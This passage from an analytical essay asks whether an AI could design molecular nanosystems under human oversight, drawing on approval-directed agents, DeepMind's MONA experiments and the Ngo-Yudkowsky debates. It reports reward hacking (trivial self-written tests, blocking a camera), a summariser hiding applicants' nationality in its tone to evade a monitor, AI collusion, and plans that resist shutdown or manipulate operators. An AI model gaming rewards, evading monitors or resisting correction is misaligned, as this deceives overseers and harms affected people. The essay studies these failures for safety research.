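Chemists have made moving parts without using a tip to place each atom. The 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry was awarded for work on molecular lifts, muscles and axles. Other chemists built "nanocars", molecules that roll on four ball-shaped carbon wheels. The fastest cars in titotal's review went 300 nm an hour, so crossing the width of a finger would take about eight years. A British team made a molecular arm that picks up a cargo molecule on one side, swings across and leaves it on the other. Changes in the acidity of the surrounding liquid drive the arm.

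In DNA origami, hundreds of short strands of DNA each stick to chosen parts of one long strand and pull it into a planned shape. Researchers have folded DNA into spheres, cubes and tiny flasks this way. One team made a DNA device that slowed the growth of tumours in mice, though titotal cautioned that many promising medical technologies turn out to be impractical.

A picomole of DNA, a tiny amount, contains about 600 billion molecules, and all of them can fold at once. No microscope can make copies nearly that fast. But the weak forces that pair the strands also make the structures soft, and the structures normally need water, which would destroy many of the reactive tools that chemists have simulated for building diamond.

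Drexler's route uses soft machines like these to build stiffer ones. titotal doubted that the first step would help, and asked why a wobbly biological arm would hold a reactive tool better than a computer-controlled microscope does. The microscope would be steadier, but DNA arms might still be useful because a chemist could make billions of them, provided that each could do some simple reaction that tolerates imprecise positioning. The cargo-carrying arm shows that molecules can move other molecules between chosen sites, but not that they can build the stiff parts that the next generation of machines would need.

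### What a billion atoms would take

A machine that placed one atom a second, an optimistic speed for a single tip, would need about 32 years to build a device of a billion atoms. The same device would take about 14,000 years at seven and a half minutes per atom, the rate at which Sugimoto's group wrote "Si" in 2008. Drexler's four-million-atom arm would take 46 days at one atom a second, or 57 years at the 2008 rate.

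Faster instruments could shorten these times considerably, since the 2008 operators spent much of their time finding the right tip. But the devices might also be larger. The Nanofactory Collaboration expected a medical nanorobot to contain "many billions of atoms". The solid diamond cube one micron wide in the earlier energy estimate would contain about 180 billion, and one tip placing an atom a second would take about 5,600 years to build it.

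A million tips working at that speed could finish a billion-atom device in 17 minutes. But they would need 1.6 billion years to make one gram of such devices, because a gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. Making a gram in a day would take about 6 × 10¹⁷ tips.

Nobody could build that many tips one by one, so the plan depends on arms that can build more arms. One of Drexler's arms, placing one atom a second, would take 46 days to copy itself. After 59 doublings, or seven and a half years, there would be enough arms to make a gram a day. Drexler hoped for about a million operations a second. At that speed, 600 billion arms would be enough, and each could place the atoms for a copy of itself in four seconds. The calculation assumes that the first arm already exists. Copying would also take longer in practice, because the calculation leaves out the arm's base, the supply of loaded tools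 and the time needed to put the parts together.

The arms would also have to be nearly identical. Sugimoto's group had to test tips until it found one that deposited the right element, which would be hopeless with 600 billion arms. The arms would have to reload themselves without touching each other, given what the simulations suggest would happen if they did. They would also need to make far fewer mistakes. If 5 per cent of placements failed, as in Basel, a billion-atom device would have 50 million faults to repair, compared with about ten if one placement in 100 million failed.

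The experiments were slow partly because the operators stopped to take images of the surface. An overseer would have no time to check each move of arms that placed a million atoms a second. She would have to approve the program and the machine's method of detecting its own errors in advance, then examine samples of the product.

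## How training on approval limits an agent

An AI that designed molecular machines would take far more steps than a person could examine. In 2014 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested how an overseer might stay in charge of such an AI without looking at every step. His essay, which appears on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, describes an agent that predicts how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if she considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. He later stated the rule formally in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* as choosing the action *a* with the highest *V*(*a*), the extent to which the operator would think *a* a good action "upon reflection".

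The agent acts on a prediction of the overseer's rating, so she seldom has to rate anything. It can also predict a judgement that she could never make in practice, such as one that would take her hours for a single step, with assistants and powerful computers to help.

A goal-directed chess program plays the moves that win, while an approval-directed one plays the moves its overseer thinks are good, so it may pass over a winning move that looks bad to her. Christiano concluded that the quality of an approval-directed agent's decisions is limited by the agent's ability or the overseer's, whichever is lower. He stated this limit, which is nearly premise 6, as a drawback of his own proposal.

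Christiano hoped to raise this limit by making the overseer more able. For example, she could rate how a chess program explores possible continuations, rather than its final move. If she hypothetically thought hard about each of the billions of small decisions in that exploration, the program might play much better than she could. She could also take advice from the agent, or use one agent to oversee a more capable successor. Christiano was "cautiously optimistic" that this would make approval-directed agents about as useful as goal-directed ones, but he listed the question among his three biggest concerns.

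Christiano thought another of the three was probably the most important. To predict ratings well, an agent might run its own search, which could turn up actions that the overseer would rate highly by mistake. He proposed making the agent's internal decisions approval-directed too, but he did not know whether anyone could build an intelligent agent that way.

The overseer's ratings must also reflect how bad each mistake would be. Suppose an agent deciding whether to drive over a bridge estimates a 1 per cent chance that it will collapse, and expects the overseer to know whether it will. If she always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, the agent will drive, because driving has a 99 per cent chance of being rated 1. Christiano proposes that she instead rate an unsafe crossing very badly and excessive caution only slightly badly. An overseer of nanosystem design would have to do the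 same for any step whose failure she could not undo.

### What MONA changes

MONA, the Google DeepMind method, is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Farquhar and colleagues presented it at a machine-learning conference in 2025. It modifies reinforcement learning, which trains a system by letting it act, scoring what happens, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. At step *t*, ordinary reinforcement learning pushes the agent towards the action with the highest expected value of

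*r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + … up to the last step,

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA pushes it towards the action with the highest value of

*r*ₜ + *A*ₜ,

where *A*ₜ is the overseer's approval of the present step. The later rewards have gone, which is what "myopic" refers to. An agent trained this way can still carry out a long plan, but only because the overseer looked ahead and rated the early steps well.

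Suppose a step earns nothing now but makes possible a reward of 1 ten steps later. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, ordinary reinforcement learning gives the step credit of about 0.90, whether or not anyone understands the connection. MONA gives the step whatever credit the overseer thinks it deserves.

MONA is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent scores well by behaving in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. It addresses only hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later payoff. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the state its current action produces and the reward and approval for that action. A MONA agent therefore still has an incentive to make a bad step look good.

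Approval can also go wrong when the overseer misjudges where a step will lead. In an interview with David Lindner, one of Farquhar's co-authors, Filan (2025) raised an objection that Ngo had made in 2020. Suppose an AI writes a book, and the overseer rates the first paragraph by imagining the rest. If she expects the book to sell well and does not realise that it will be propaganda for AI, she will reward the opening. The agent then learns the first step of a long, bad plan, although it was trained to optimise only one paragraph at a time. An overseer could make the same mistake by approving the first component of a machine that she wrongly expects to be beneficial.

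### Three experiments

Farquhar's team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three small tasks. In the main comparisons, both agents got the same feedback and differed only in whether rewards from later steps counted towards earlier ones.

The simplest task uses a four-by-four grid, where an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so the agent should score only once. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) draws on results the team released for agents with neural networks. In those results, the ordinary agent cheated 91.5 per cent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

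The approval in that comparison was ideal, because Farquhar and colleagues calculated it from a program that already solved the task in the intended way. People overseeing the design of a nanosystem would have no such program. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the fully myopic agent did the task less consistently. Letting the agent count a few steps of future reward could restore its performance without leading it to cheat, but letting it count many more brought the cheating back.

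In a programming task, a language model wrote ten tests and then the code they would check. A second language model scored the tests for correctness but was not instructed to check whether they covered the whole problem. The code earned reward for passing the agent's own tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a function to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten training runs of each kind, the ordinary agents earned more training reward than the MONA agents but did worse on thorough tests that the researchers had withheld.

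Filan asked why the MONA agent did not write trivial tests too, since they are correct and would earn as much reward. Lindner said that the second language model probably favoured thorough tests a little without being told to, and that the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. He thought this slight preference was a fair imitation of a human overseer, who would find ten identical tests odd without being able to say exactly what was wrong. On his account, MONA removes the pressure towards bad tests, but the overseer's rough sense of quality still has to favour good ones.

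MONA does not stop cheating within a single step either. Some agents wrote code with a special case for each test, and the researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs.

In the last task, a language model summarised each loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers invented the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any hint of nationality in the summary. A right decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

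The ordinary agents scored above that limit and received almost no penalties from the monitor. They had learned to describe applicants of one nationality in gloomier terms and to use that tone to make the decision. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, these agents' scores fell sharply. The MONA agents scored close to 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect their scores.

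Farquhar's team then changed the approval to depend on results. A fixed copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the quality of that decision became the summary's approval. The MONA agent started hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries again. The team concluded that approval must depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what the plan achieves.

These experiments are good evidence that MONA can prevent cheating that an overseer would miss. They are weaker evidence about premise 6, because every task had a good solution that the overseer would rate well, and none required a step that looked like a mistake.

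### What the agent gives up

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this limitation with "Move 37", which AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later called it brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because its overseer would have rated the move badly. Go has an exact definition of winning, so the surprising move could only be a good one. In most real tasks the score is imperfect, so a strategy that nobody understands may be brilliant or may be exploiting a flaw in the score.

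An agent trained on approval can still do better than its overseer. It can find steps that the overseer would not have thought of, provided that she can recognise their value. A chess teacher sometimes overlooks a good move that she would recognise if a pupil pointed it out, and an agent that proposed many moves for her to rate would catch some of these. It could also work much faster and on a larger scale than she could. Farquhar's team prove that if approval measures how well an expert would do if she took over after the agent's action, an agent that always takes the action with the highest sum of reward and approval will do at least as well as the expert.

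The team does not recommend MONA for today's systems, because agents trained with it usually earn less measured reward and developers can still notice and correct most cheating. They developed it for AI much more capable than people, the kind Yudkowsky thinks a pivotal act requires.

### A scaffold and a linkage

An invented example from nanosystem design shows how training on approval limits an agent. An AI must choose how to hold a reactive molecule at the end of a molecular arm. It could use a familiar scaffold of folded DNA, or a strange linkage with an arrangement of bonds no chemist has tried. Each number is the chance that an arm built that way will work.

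| Design | True chance | Overseer's rating | Her rating after a successful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scaffold | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Strange linkage | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Suppose the choice of design brings no immediate reward, and a working arm earns 1 at the end. An agent trained on outcomes builds both kinds many times. The scaffold earns 0.3 on average and the linkage 0.9 (if γ is 1), so the agent learns to use the linkage. Under MONA, the agent is trained on the immediate reward plus the overseer's rating, which is 0 + 0.6 for the scaffold and 0 + 0.2 for the linkage. It therefore learns to use the scaffold, which is a third as likely to work. Even if the overseer discovered that she had overrated the scaffold and cut its rating to 0.3, the scaffold would still score higher than the linkage.

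The same ratings can also protect the overseer. Another arm might never work but shed fragments that make the sensor report success every time. The outcome-trained agent would learn to build this arm because the arm scores 1. If the fragments look odd to her and she rates the arm 0.1, the approval-trained agent would not. Since she rates both odd designs low, she doesn't need to work out which one is a trick.

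Suppose a chemist can fix one linkage to a surface and pull on it with a microscope tip. If the linkage holds, the overseer raises her rating of it to 0.7, and the approval-trained agent chooses it. She may still have no idea why it works. The training rule has not changed, but she now has evidence that the linkage holds.

She must also approve the test, and she may not think it worthwhile. Say she gives the linkage one chance in five of passing. Her overall rating of 0.2 then implies a rating of 0.075 if it fails, because 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.075 = 0.2. After a failure she would go back to the scaffold, so she values testing first at 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.62. That is only 0.02 better than building the scaffold without a test, so she would refuse a test whose cost outweighed that gain. But if the linkage would pass, the test would raise the true chance of a working arm from 0.3 to 0.9.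 An overseer who underrates a strange design will also underrate experiments on it, so she may reject them unless she sets money aside for testing things she doubts.

### Approving what one cannot predict

An overseer can approve a step as a safe test. For example, if she cannot predict whether a linkage will hold, she can approve pulling on one in a sealed chamber to find out, as long as she is confident that this will hurt nobody. MONA helps because the agent gets no reward from later steps, so its training gives it no reason to rig the test in favour of a design it will propose afterwards. The programming experiment shows that an agent trained on outcomes does have such a reason.

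Under MONA, approval can't depend on what the rated action led to, but the overseer can use a test result from an earlier action when she rates the next one. In the discussion of a blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, one of them went a little further and recommended that the overseer of an agent using a computer see the immediate result of each action before rating it. But an overseer could easily start approving every design that had tested well without asking why. That would in effect train the agent on outcomes, and the cheating could return as it did with the loans.

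This way of approving does not control anything the test does not measure. A linkage may survive one pull and break after a billion, or react with something that was not in the chamber. She also has to judge correctly, before the first trial, that the chamber is safe. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step safely smaller than one that could do unacceptable harm, but admit that nobody knows how small that is for an agent far more capable than people.

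The overseer could also approve a search procedure and its scoring rule, as Christiano suggested for chess. For example, she might approve a program that generates a million linkages, simulates each one, and keeps the one that wobbles least. She can understand every part of the program without being able to predict which linkage it will keep or see why that one wobbles least.

The winning linkage may rank first because of an error in the simulator. If all million linkages were equally good and the simulator made random errors that followed a bell curve, the winner's score would be too high by nearly five standard deviations. Real errors are worse than random ones, because a large search will favour whatever kind of structure the simulator overrates. This is a practical worry in mechanosynthesis, where simulations of the germanium tool for building diamond already disagree about how reliably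 it works.

One advantage of searching in a simulator, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, is that the agent gets no reward for exploiting features of the real world that the simulator leaves out. For example, a simulator that contained only atoms could not reward a plan for deceiving people. But if the whole search counts as a single step, MONA does not stop the search from exploiting flaws in its scoring rule, so the overseer has to make sure that the rule is a good one.

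She could also use AI help to decide what to approve. One participant in the blog discussion proposed that AI debaters should argue over which of two steps was better until a human was convinced, and that an AI judge should learn to imitate the human's choices. The human would prefer several steps she could follow to one leap she couldn't, even if the leap was correct. Under that rule, she would choose the scaffold over the strange linkage until an AI had broken the case for the linkage into steps she understood.

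The assistance can also hide problems. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an overseer who uses a prediction market to rate the loan summaries. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly bet that the summary will lead to a high score. The overseer would see only the price and would unknowingly reward the cheating.

Heath tried replacing the ideal approval in the camera game with approval from simple statistical models trained on examples of good and bad play. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did what its designers intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. That may be because the approval was imperfect, or only because training was short, since the run lasted 1,536 steps and the original runs lasted about a million. Heath did most of the runs only once, and he warns that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat.

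Whatever form the assistance takes, the overseer does not control the assistant's mistakes or aims. If the assistant is a copy of the agent, it may share the agent's blind spots or collude with it. If the assistant knows much more chemistry than the overseer, she may be unable to tell a true explanation of the linkage from a merely convincing one.

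## Whether the design work needs open-ended search and a model of the world

An overseer can approve a search through a million linkages in advance because she knows what the program will vary and how it will score the results. Yudkowsky doubts that such searches would be enough to design a nanosystem. He thinks the designer would have to form its own ideas about how the world works, plan experiments to test them, and choose among actions that take effect through laboratories and people. If he is right, an overseer would find it much harder to predict what the search might consider.

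### Hypotheses and experiments

When Ngo and Yudkowsky debated this in September 2021, they came closest to agreeing on mathematics. Ngo suggested that an AI could become far better than people at proving theorems without having any goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky thought this might be possible. A program could memorise an enormous number of fairly shallow patterns in proofs, and a simple outer program, like the one that directs a game-playing engine, could decide which lines of proof to explore. Neither program would have to understand itself. He was not sure this would work, but nothing he believed about intelligence ruled it out.

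He thought science was harder to keep narrow, partly because people have to judge its results, while a computer can check a formal proof. Scientists also have to invent hypotheses about the real world, so an AI that did their work would need some model of that world. Designing experiments already involves a search for actions with particular consequences, because the scientist has to find a set-up whose outcome depends on which hypothesis is true.

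Suppose a linkage breaks when a chemist pulls on it. The wrong bond may have formed, water may have leaked into the chamber, or the microscope tip may have changed shape. To find out which, an AI would have to choose between baking the chamber, replacing the tip and making the linkage again. It would need to know something about pumps and tips as well as molecules, and about the mistakes technicians make if the cause was a mislabelled sample.

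Ngo replied that modelling the world comes in degrees, from physics equations that are hardly different from mathematics to people moving around in physical bodies. An AI that studied a file of results from a particle collider would have little reason to learn that it was an AI. Yudkowsky agreed that interpreting data the AI had no part in collecting would be "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science", but he could not think of a pivotal act that needed only this ability.

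Ngo also thought an agent could have a little of the ability to reason about its effects on the world without having a lot. Yudkowsky answered that the amount matters less than the underlying ability. He said that asking the 16th century for a single mRNA vaccine would be asking for nearly as much as asking for millions. That is true of vaccines because most of the work comes before the first dose, but it is less clear that causal reasoning works the same way. A route planner predicts the effects of its choices on a journey, and nobody expects it to start predicting anything else. Yudkowsky allowed for an intermediate system that reasons about causes in only one preprogrammed domain. A program that designs molecules in a chemistry simulator fits that description fairly well.

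### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky uses a comparison with driving to argue that such a system would not stay narrow. It would be very hard to build an AI that drives red cars well but could not easily learn to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have almost everything in common. Its makers might train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still have the skill. He thinks designing nanosystems and outwitting people are similarly related, because the methods that solve one hard problem also solve others.

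His main evidence is human evolution. Our ancestors had more children if they were good at things like chipping stone axes and scheming against each other, and the same genes later made nuclear power possible. He also mentioned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which had a simpler design and a wider range of abilities than he had predicted in his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected AI to need separate training for each field.

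Yudkowsky's comparison with cars assumes much of what he needs to show. A car's color doesn't affect how it is driven, so driving skill carries over from one color to another. Designing a molecular bearing and persuading a technician may have much less in common.

Ngo thought people were a special case. The human genome can pass on very little knowledge, so each child has to relearn almost everything, which favors a general ability to learn. Our ancestors also had to survive outdoors and compete for status. An AI trained on mathematics or chemistry would face none of this, so Ngo expected it to lack many of the traits that make people seek power. He proposed asking how much more reward a nanoengineering AI would get from starting to model humans than from improving at nanoengineering. Yudkowsky objected that evolution never rewarded nuclear engineering either, and they did not settle the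 point.

One of Ngo's examples was long-term memory. If developers trained an AI only on experiments lasting hours or days, it might interpret the data very well but lose track of what it was doing after a month. Yudkowsky considered such limits an obvious precaution, but he did not think precautions like these would make the problem safe. He noted that researchers had trained one language model on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words), as he recalled, and found that it could handle about 4,000.

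Ngo and Yudkowsky later discussed whether an AI without much general intelligence could do science at all. Ngo noted that even the least able people are general thinkers, as Einstein was. He found it odd to suppose that narrow AI would surpass the least able people at research but stop just short of Einstein. Yudkowsky said that narrow AI would probably not surpass even the least able people. He thought GPT-3's skill at rearranging scientific sentences gave it no ability to invent a hand axe or design nanotechnology.

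Yudkowsky asked whether an AI could be good only at nanosystems, without being superhuman at manipulating people, and answered, "Perhaps, but not by default." He expected the first AI able to do the work to be general, because that would be easier to build, and he thought its makers would have at most two years to find an alternative. This is a weaker claim than premise 5, which says that the work itself requires open-ended search. If a narrow designer is possible but slow to develop, an overseer's main obstacle is that a less careful competitor may finish first.

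### Plans that stay on course

Ngo suggested an AI that would write plans for people to read but would not carry them out. Yudkowsky thought this missed the source of the danger, and he illustrated why with an imaginary time machine that has no mind and emits whatever output will in fact lead to the most paperclips. If instructions for nanomachines that kill its builders would lead to the most paperclips, it will emit those instructions. The machine selects strongly among "paths through time", and some of the paths that score well are lethal.

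Soares compared the same idea to a laser. The actions in a plan that works don't undo one another, much as the light waves in a laser beam keep in step. A plan that trades five oranges for two apples and then two apples for four oranges loses an orange for nothing. To hit a small, distant target, a plan also has to correct itself, as a laser would have to refocus in fog and find a way around mirrors. In this analogy, switching the AI off scatters the beam, and changing its goal puts a mirror in front of it. People who want to be able to do these things are therefore asking for a plan that overcomes every obstacle except the ones they create. Yudkowsky called this a good analogy.

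Some parts of the GPU task need open-ended search and a model of the world much more than others. The design of a molecular bearing does not correct itself, so if it is wrong, the bearing jams and somebody has to draw another. A project to build a working factory has to react to failures, but its managers can do that. Machines that hunt for GPUs outdoors would have to get past the GPU owners' countermeasures by themselves.

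Ngo asked whether training could make an AI spend 99 per cent of its effort on the technical problem and only 1 per cent on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI designing nanosystems would be lethal if it spent even 1 per cent of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. He conceded that an AI that planned only for hypothetical situations might be noticeably safer, but its operators could make it dangerous just by describing the real world as the hypothetical situation.

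*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* returned to the question two months later. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, argued that a written plan can cause a catastrophe only if it is too complicated for the people following it to notice where it leads. He thought there was a reasonable chance that an AI could help with a pivotal act before its plans became that complicated. Yudkowsky said that asking for a system weak enough to be safe but strong enough to save the world was nearly always like asking for "nonwet water".

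Shah expects AI systems to move gradually from shallow rules of thumb to deeper planning, and he takes Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change. Ngo's objection was more basic, because he was not convinced that Yudkowsky's idea of consequentialism was precise enough to predict anything. He asked for examples of predictions made from it in advance. Yudkowsky replied that some useful ideas are more like probability theory than like Newton's law of gravity, and that it was a mistake to judge both by the same standard. If he is right, the idea alone cannot show how much search designing a nanosystem needs, and the best evidence comes from the design work itself.

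### Many systems with limited jobs

Drexler does not think that designing nanosystems requires a single powerful agent. He objects to treating superintelligence as a kind of mind, a habit that his *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) traces to a model researchers first developed as an idealised picture of human decision-makers. He said in a 2018 talk that AI systems perform tasks "in bounded time with bounded resources". His *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015) had already proposed combining specialised problem-solvers into engineering systems that would lack risky kinds of agency. He had similarly replaced free-living assemblers with fixed factories in his plans for nanotechnology.

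In an engineering project of this sort, some AI systems would propose designs, and others would test them against predictive models or look for ways to break them. Drexler accepts that people may not understand what the systems exchange while they work on a proposal. Human engineers also need drawings and software because ordinary language can't express a complicated design. He thinks a plan of action is easier to read because it lists concrete actions, and that people should favour proposals with clear explanations that survive scrutiny. According to MIRI's summary of the 2021 debates, Ngo was optimistic about something similar, training agents by rewarding them for doing well on bounded tasks.

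Drexler's systems might cooperate against the people using them. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, an essay that reuses part of the 2019 report, argues that people can readily prevent collusion among systems that only answer questions. Drexler thinks making the systems deliberately different helps. Yudkowsky told him that twenty entities much smarter than people would find a way to cooperate if they all benefited. Yudkowsky would prefer one AI that thinks only about nanotechnology, with an alarm that goes off if it starts to think about minds. He thought this safer than a group of AIs that watch one another, because the watchers would have to think about deception all the time. He expected either approach to fail.

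Soares raised a different objection, which Drexler quotes. He expects that if developers split an AI into separate services, either the parts will be too weak to matter or one of them will have enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem. Another commenter thought a set of focused systems might be good enough but could take more than a hundred times the resources of a general system to develop. He compared the general approach to breeding animals and Drexler's to writing an organism's DNA from scratch.

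One objection is that nobody could design the technologies for a pivotal act without thinking about minds. This is a weak objection to a narrow system that designs a sealed factory, since gears and reaction tools have no psychology. It is much stronger for devices that have to hold out against the people who own GPUs. Drexler's own proposal also involves reasoning about minds. He wants AI to help build defences before dangerous systems appear, and he recommends heavy investment in "state-of-the-art hostile planning" to test them. A system that plans an attack has to predict what the defenders will do. Limiting its time and resources might make it safer, but it would still need to know about people.

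### What protein-design programs do

Drexler (2024) argued in *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology* that deep learning's breakthroughs in protein engineering had opened a path to molecular machinery. Protein engineering is the best available test of how far narrow tools can go, because designers can check their predictions in a laboratory.

A protein 100 amino acids long has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, because each position can hold any of 20 amino acids. *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that designs proteins to bind to a chosen target. It starts with a random sequence and uses AlphaFold 2 to predict how the protein and its target would fit together. It then calculates which changes to the sequence would improve the predicted fit, makes them, and repeats this many times. Another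 neural network rewrites the parts of the protein that do not touch the target, and filters reject designs that look unstable. When the researchers made the proteins, 10 to 100 per cent of the designs bound, depending on the target.

Antibodies have been harder, because they bind their targets with flexible loops. Chai Discovery (2025) reported in *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* that its model had designed antibodies or smaller relatives of them for 52 targets, with at most 20 designs tested for each. About 16 per cent of the designs bound, but for half of the targets none did. The company was reporting on its own product.

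Enzymes are a closer comparison with mechanosynthesis because they have to make or break bonds and then release the product. Lauko, Pellock and colleagues (2025), in *Computational design of serine hydrolases*, designed enzymes that split ester bonds in several steps. They generated protein shapes with RFdiffusion, a program that works by gradually removing noise. They then used another network to check whether the reactive atoms would stay in position at each step, because an enzyme that performs only the first step stays stuck to its product. Their best enzyme had an efficiency of 2.2 × 10⁵ per molar per second, which is typical of natural enzymes. However, the test molecules were easy to split, and the team tried several rounds of designs before it succeeded.

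Chemists do not always know which features of a design matter. Listov, Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Complete computational design of high-efficiency Kemp elimination enzymes*, designed enzymes for a test reaction that has no known natural enzyme. Their method relied mostly on calculating the forces between atoms, and it used fragments of natural proteins. One design had an efficiency of 12,700 per molar per second, about a hundred times better than earlier designs that came straight from a computer. When they changed an amino acid that every previous design had treated as essential, the efficiency rose above 100,000. An overseer who relied on expert opinion would have rated that change badly, but she could have approved making the protein to test it.

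All these programs search, some of them extensively, but only among proteins. BindCraft does not hypothesize about why a design failed, plan the next experiment or retain information from the last one. It works without these abilities because people supplied the knowledge beforehand. AlphaFold 2 learned from well over 100,000 structures that biologists had measured over about half a century. People also chose the targets, picked the reactions, set the filters, made the proteins and decided what to do after a failure.

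The programs do one piece of scientific work better than any person could, and their skill has not spread to anything else. This is better evidence for Ngo than for Yudkowsky, who doubted in 2021 that narrow AI would do better science than even the least able people. Yudkowsky can reasonably reply that he had said people might safely use a successor to AlphaFold if nanomachines posed no new kind of problem. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and small molecules, but nobody has used it to design a nanofactory.

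### The general agents of 2026

The strongest AI systems of 2026 are general agents. Developers train one system to write software, use a computer, search the literature and work on a task for hours, and it can also discuss politics or chemistry. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, written by Ngo and Yudkowsky in the same month as the first debate, records that Ngo expected AI to become superhuman at theorem-proving and many types of scientific research, and that Yudkowsky seemed not to. Ngo seems to have been right that training shapes which traits appear. But companies found that customers wanted AI that could act for long periods, so they trained for the traits he had hoped AI scientists would lack.

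General AI systems can quickly overtake specialised ones, as they did in mathematics. In 2024, Google DeepMind took the narrow route that Yudkowsky had considered possible and reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with two systems it had built for mathematics. A year later, DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores from general language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose.

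In biology, general agents have begun to take over some of the planning. In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies*, Swanson and colleagues (2025) gave language models roles such as immunologist and computational biologist. The models discussed how to design small antibodies against new variants of the virus, decided to modify existing ones, and wrote a procedure in which AlphaFold and other narrow programs did most of the molecular design. A human researcher gave general guidance, and people did the laboratory work. Of the 92 designs, two bound recent variants better than the original antibodies did.

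Drexler argued in 2025 in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, that even being a generalist is becoming a specialised role. On that view, the agent that coordinates a project is one more component with a limited job. But the coordinator is also the component most likely to know that it is an AI, who its overseers are and what they want to hear. Soares's objection still applies to the agent that uses the protein programs, even if those programs are as narrow as Drexler wants.

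### How the answer changes from stage to stage

The protein results show that designing single parts doesn't require open-ended search. A program can look for a binder or an enzyme using a model that covers little more than molecules, and an overseer can approve the program, how it scores candidates, and the tests that follow. This is less certain for stiff diamondoid parts. There is no large collection of measured examples to train on, so a program would have to rely on simulations, which already give conflicting results for simple tools. More accurate simulations would help, and they would not need to include people.

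Whole machines are harder to design because their parts affect one another. Suppose a machine has 30 joints, and each design for a joint has a 30 per cent chance of working. If the designers can test joints separately and try ten designs for each, they have about a 42 per cent chance of finding a working version of all 30. If they had to build the whole machine with one design for each joint, the chance would be about 2 in 10 quadrillion. Separate testing helps this much only if a joint that works alone also works inside the machine. *Computational design of mechanically coupled axle-rotor protein assemblies* (Courbet et al., 2022) describes designed protein rings that fitted around protein axles. Microscope images showed the parts in several rotational positions, but nothing drove them in a chosen direction. A narrow program might eventually design a complete motor or assembler, since its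 model would still cover only physics and chemistry, but nobody has shown that one can.

Yudkowsky's argument about science becomes convincing when applied to planning the project. Somebody has to decide why a part failed, which instrument to distrust and whether to abandon diamond for another material, and no list made in advance will contain every possibility. These decisions require open-ended search and a model of laboratories. But people already make them, and could continue to while narrow programs designed the parts. Yudkowsky wants a better planner because he thinks a pivotal act takes nanoengineering noticeably beyond human ability. Otherwise, he said, he would gather the smartest people he could find and start. His reason is weak if the difficulty is mostly in designing parts. But if it is mostly in choosing what to try next, human planners may be too slow, and the obvious replacement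 is a general agent that proposes one experiment at a time for approval.

Operating in the open world requires the broadest model of it. The devices that hunt for GPUs, or an AI advising their owners, would have to keep adjusting as opponents changed their methods, which is the behaviour Soares compared to a laser. A narrow chemistry program could not do this. But the difficulty comes from people trying to defeat the machines, so a pivotal act that used a sealed factory to make something nobody wanted to evade would avoid most of it.

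## Whether people can check a design they could not have produced

Yudkowsky's list of June 2022 argues that people could not safely decide whether to build an AI's design, however the AI arrived at it. In point 28 he argues that an AI that understands a subject better than its overseers will consider options that would never occur to them, so they cannot examine all its options or foresee everything its output would do. In point 29 he argues that an output takes effect in a huge world that people only partly understand, so they cannot tell by inspecting it whether the results will be good. Because a plan for a pivotal act would depend on facts people don't know, he concludes in point 30 that no output of an AI is both "humanly checkable" and able to save the world once somebody has checked it.

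If an overseer can reliably test the option the AI chose, she need not worry much about the ones it rejected. Yudkowsky's other two points matter more, but they set a high standard, because he asks whether she could foresee all the effects. He says nobody could do that even with an equally clever human who was trying to fool them. Governments license drugs and aircraft without meeting this standard, but they can withdraw a bad drug, which may not be possible with a swarm that copies itself.

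In point 36, Yudkowsky imagines showing people in the thirteenth century the correct design of an air conditioner. They could follow every pipe and still not know why the air came out cold. The machine compresses a gas, which sheds heat outdoors and condenses, then evaporates indoors and absorbs heat. Nobody at the time knew that gases behave this way. Yudkowsky uses the comparison mainly for human minds, which he thinks people understand very poorly. He argues that a clever AI could therefore manipulate a person by methods that would look like magic even to someone who saw the whole plan. The comparison applies equally to a molecular machine that relies on undiscovered chemistry.

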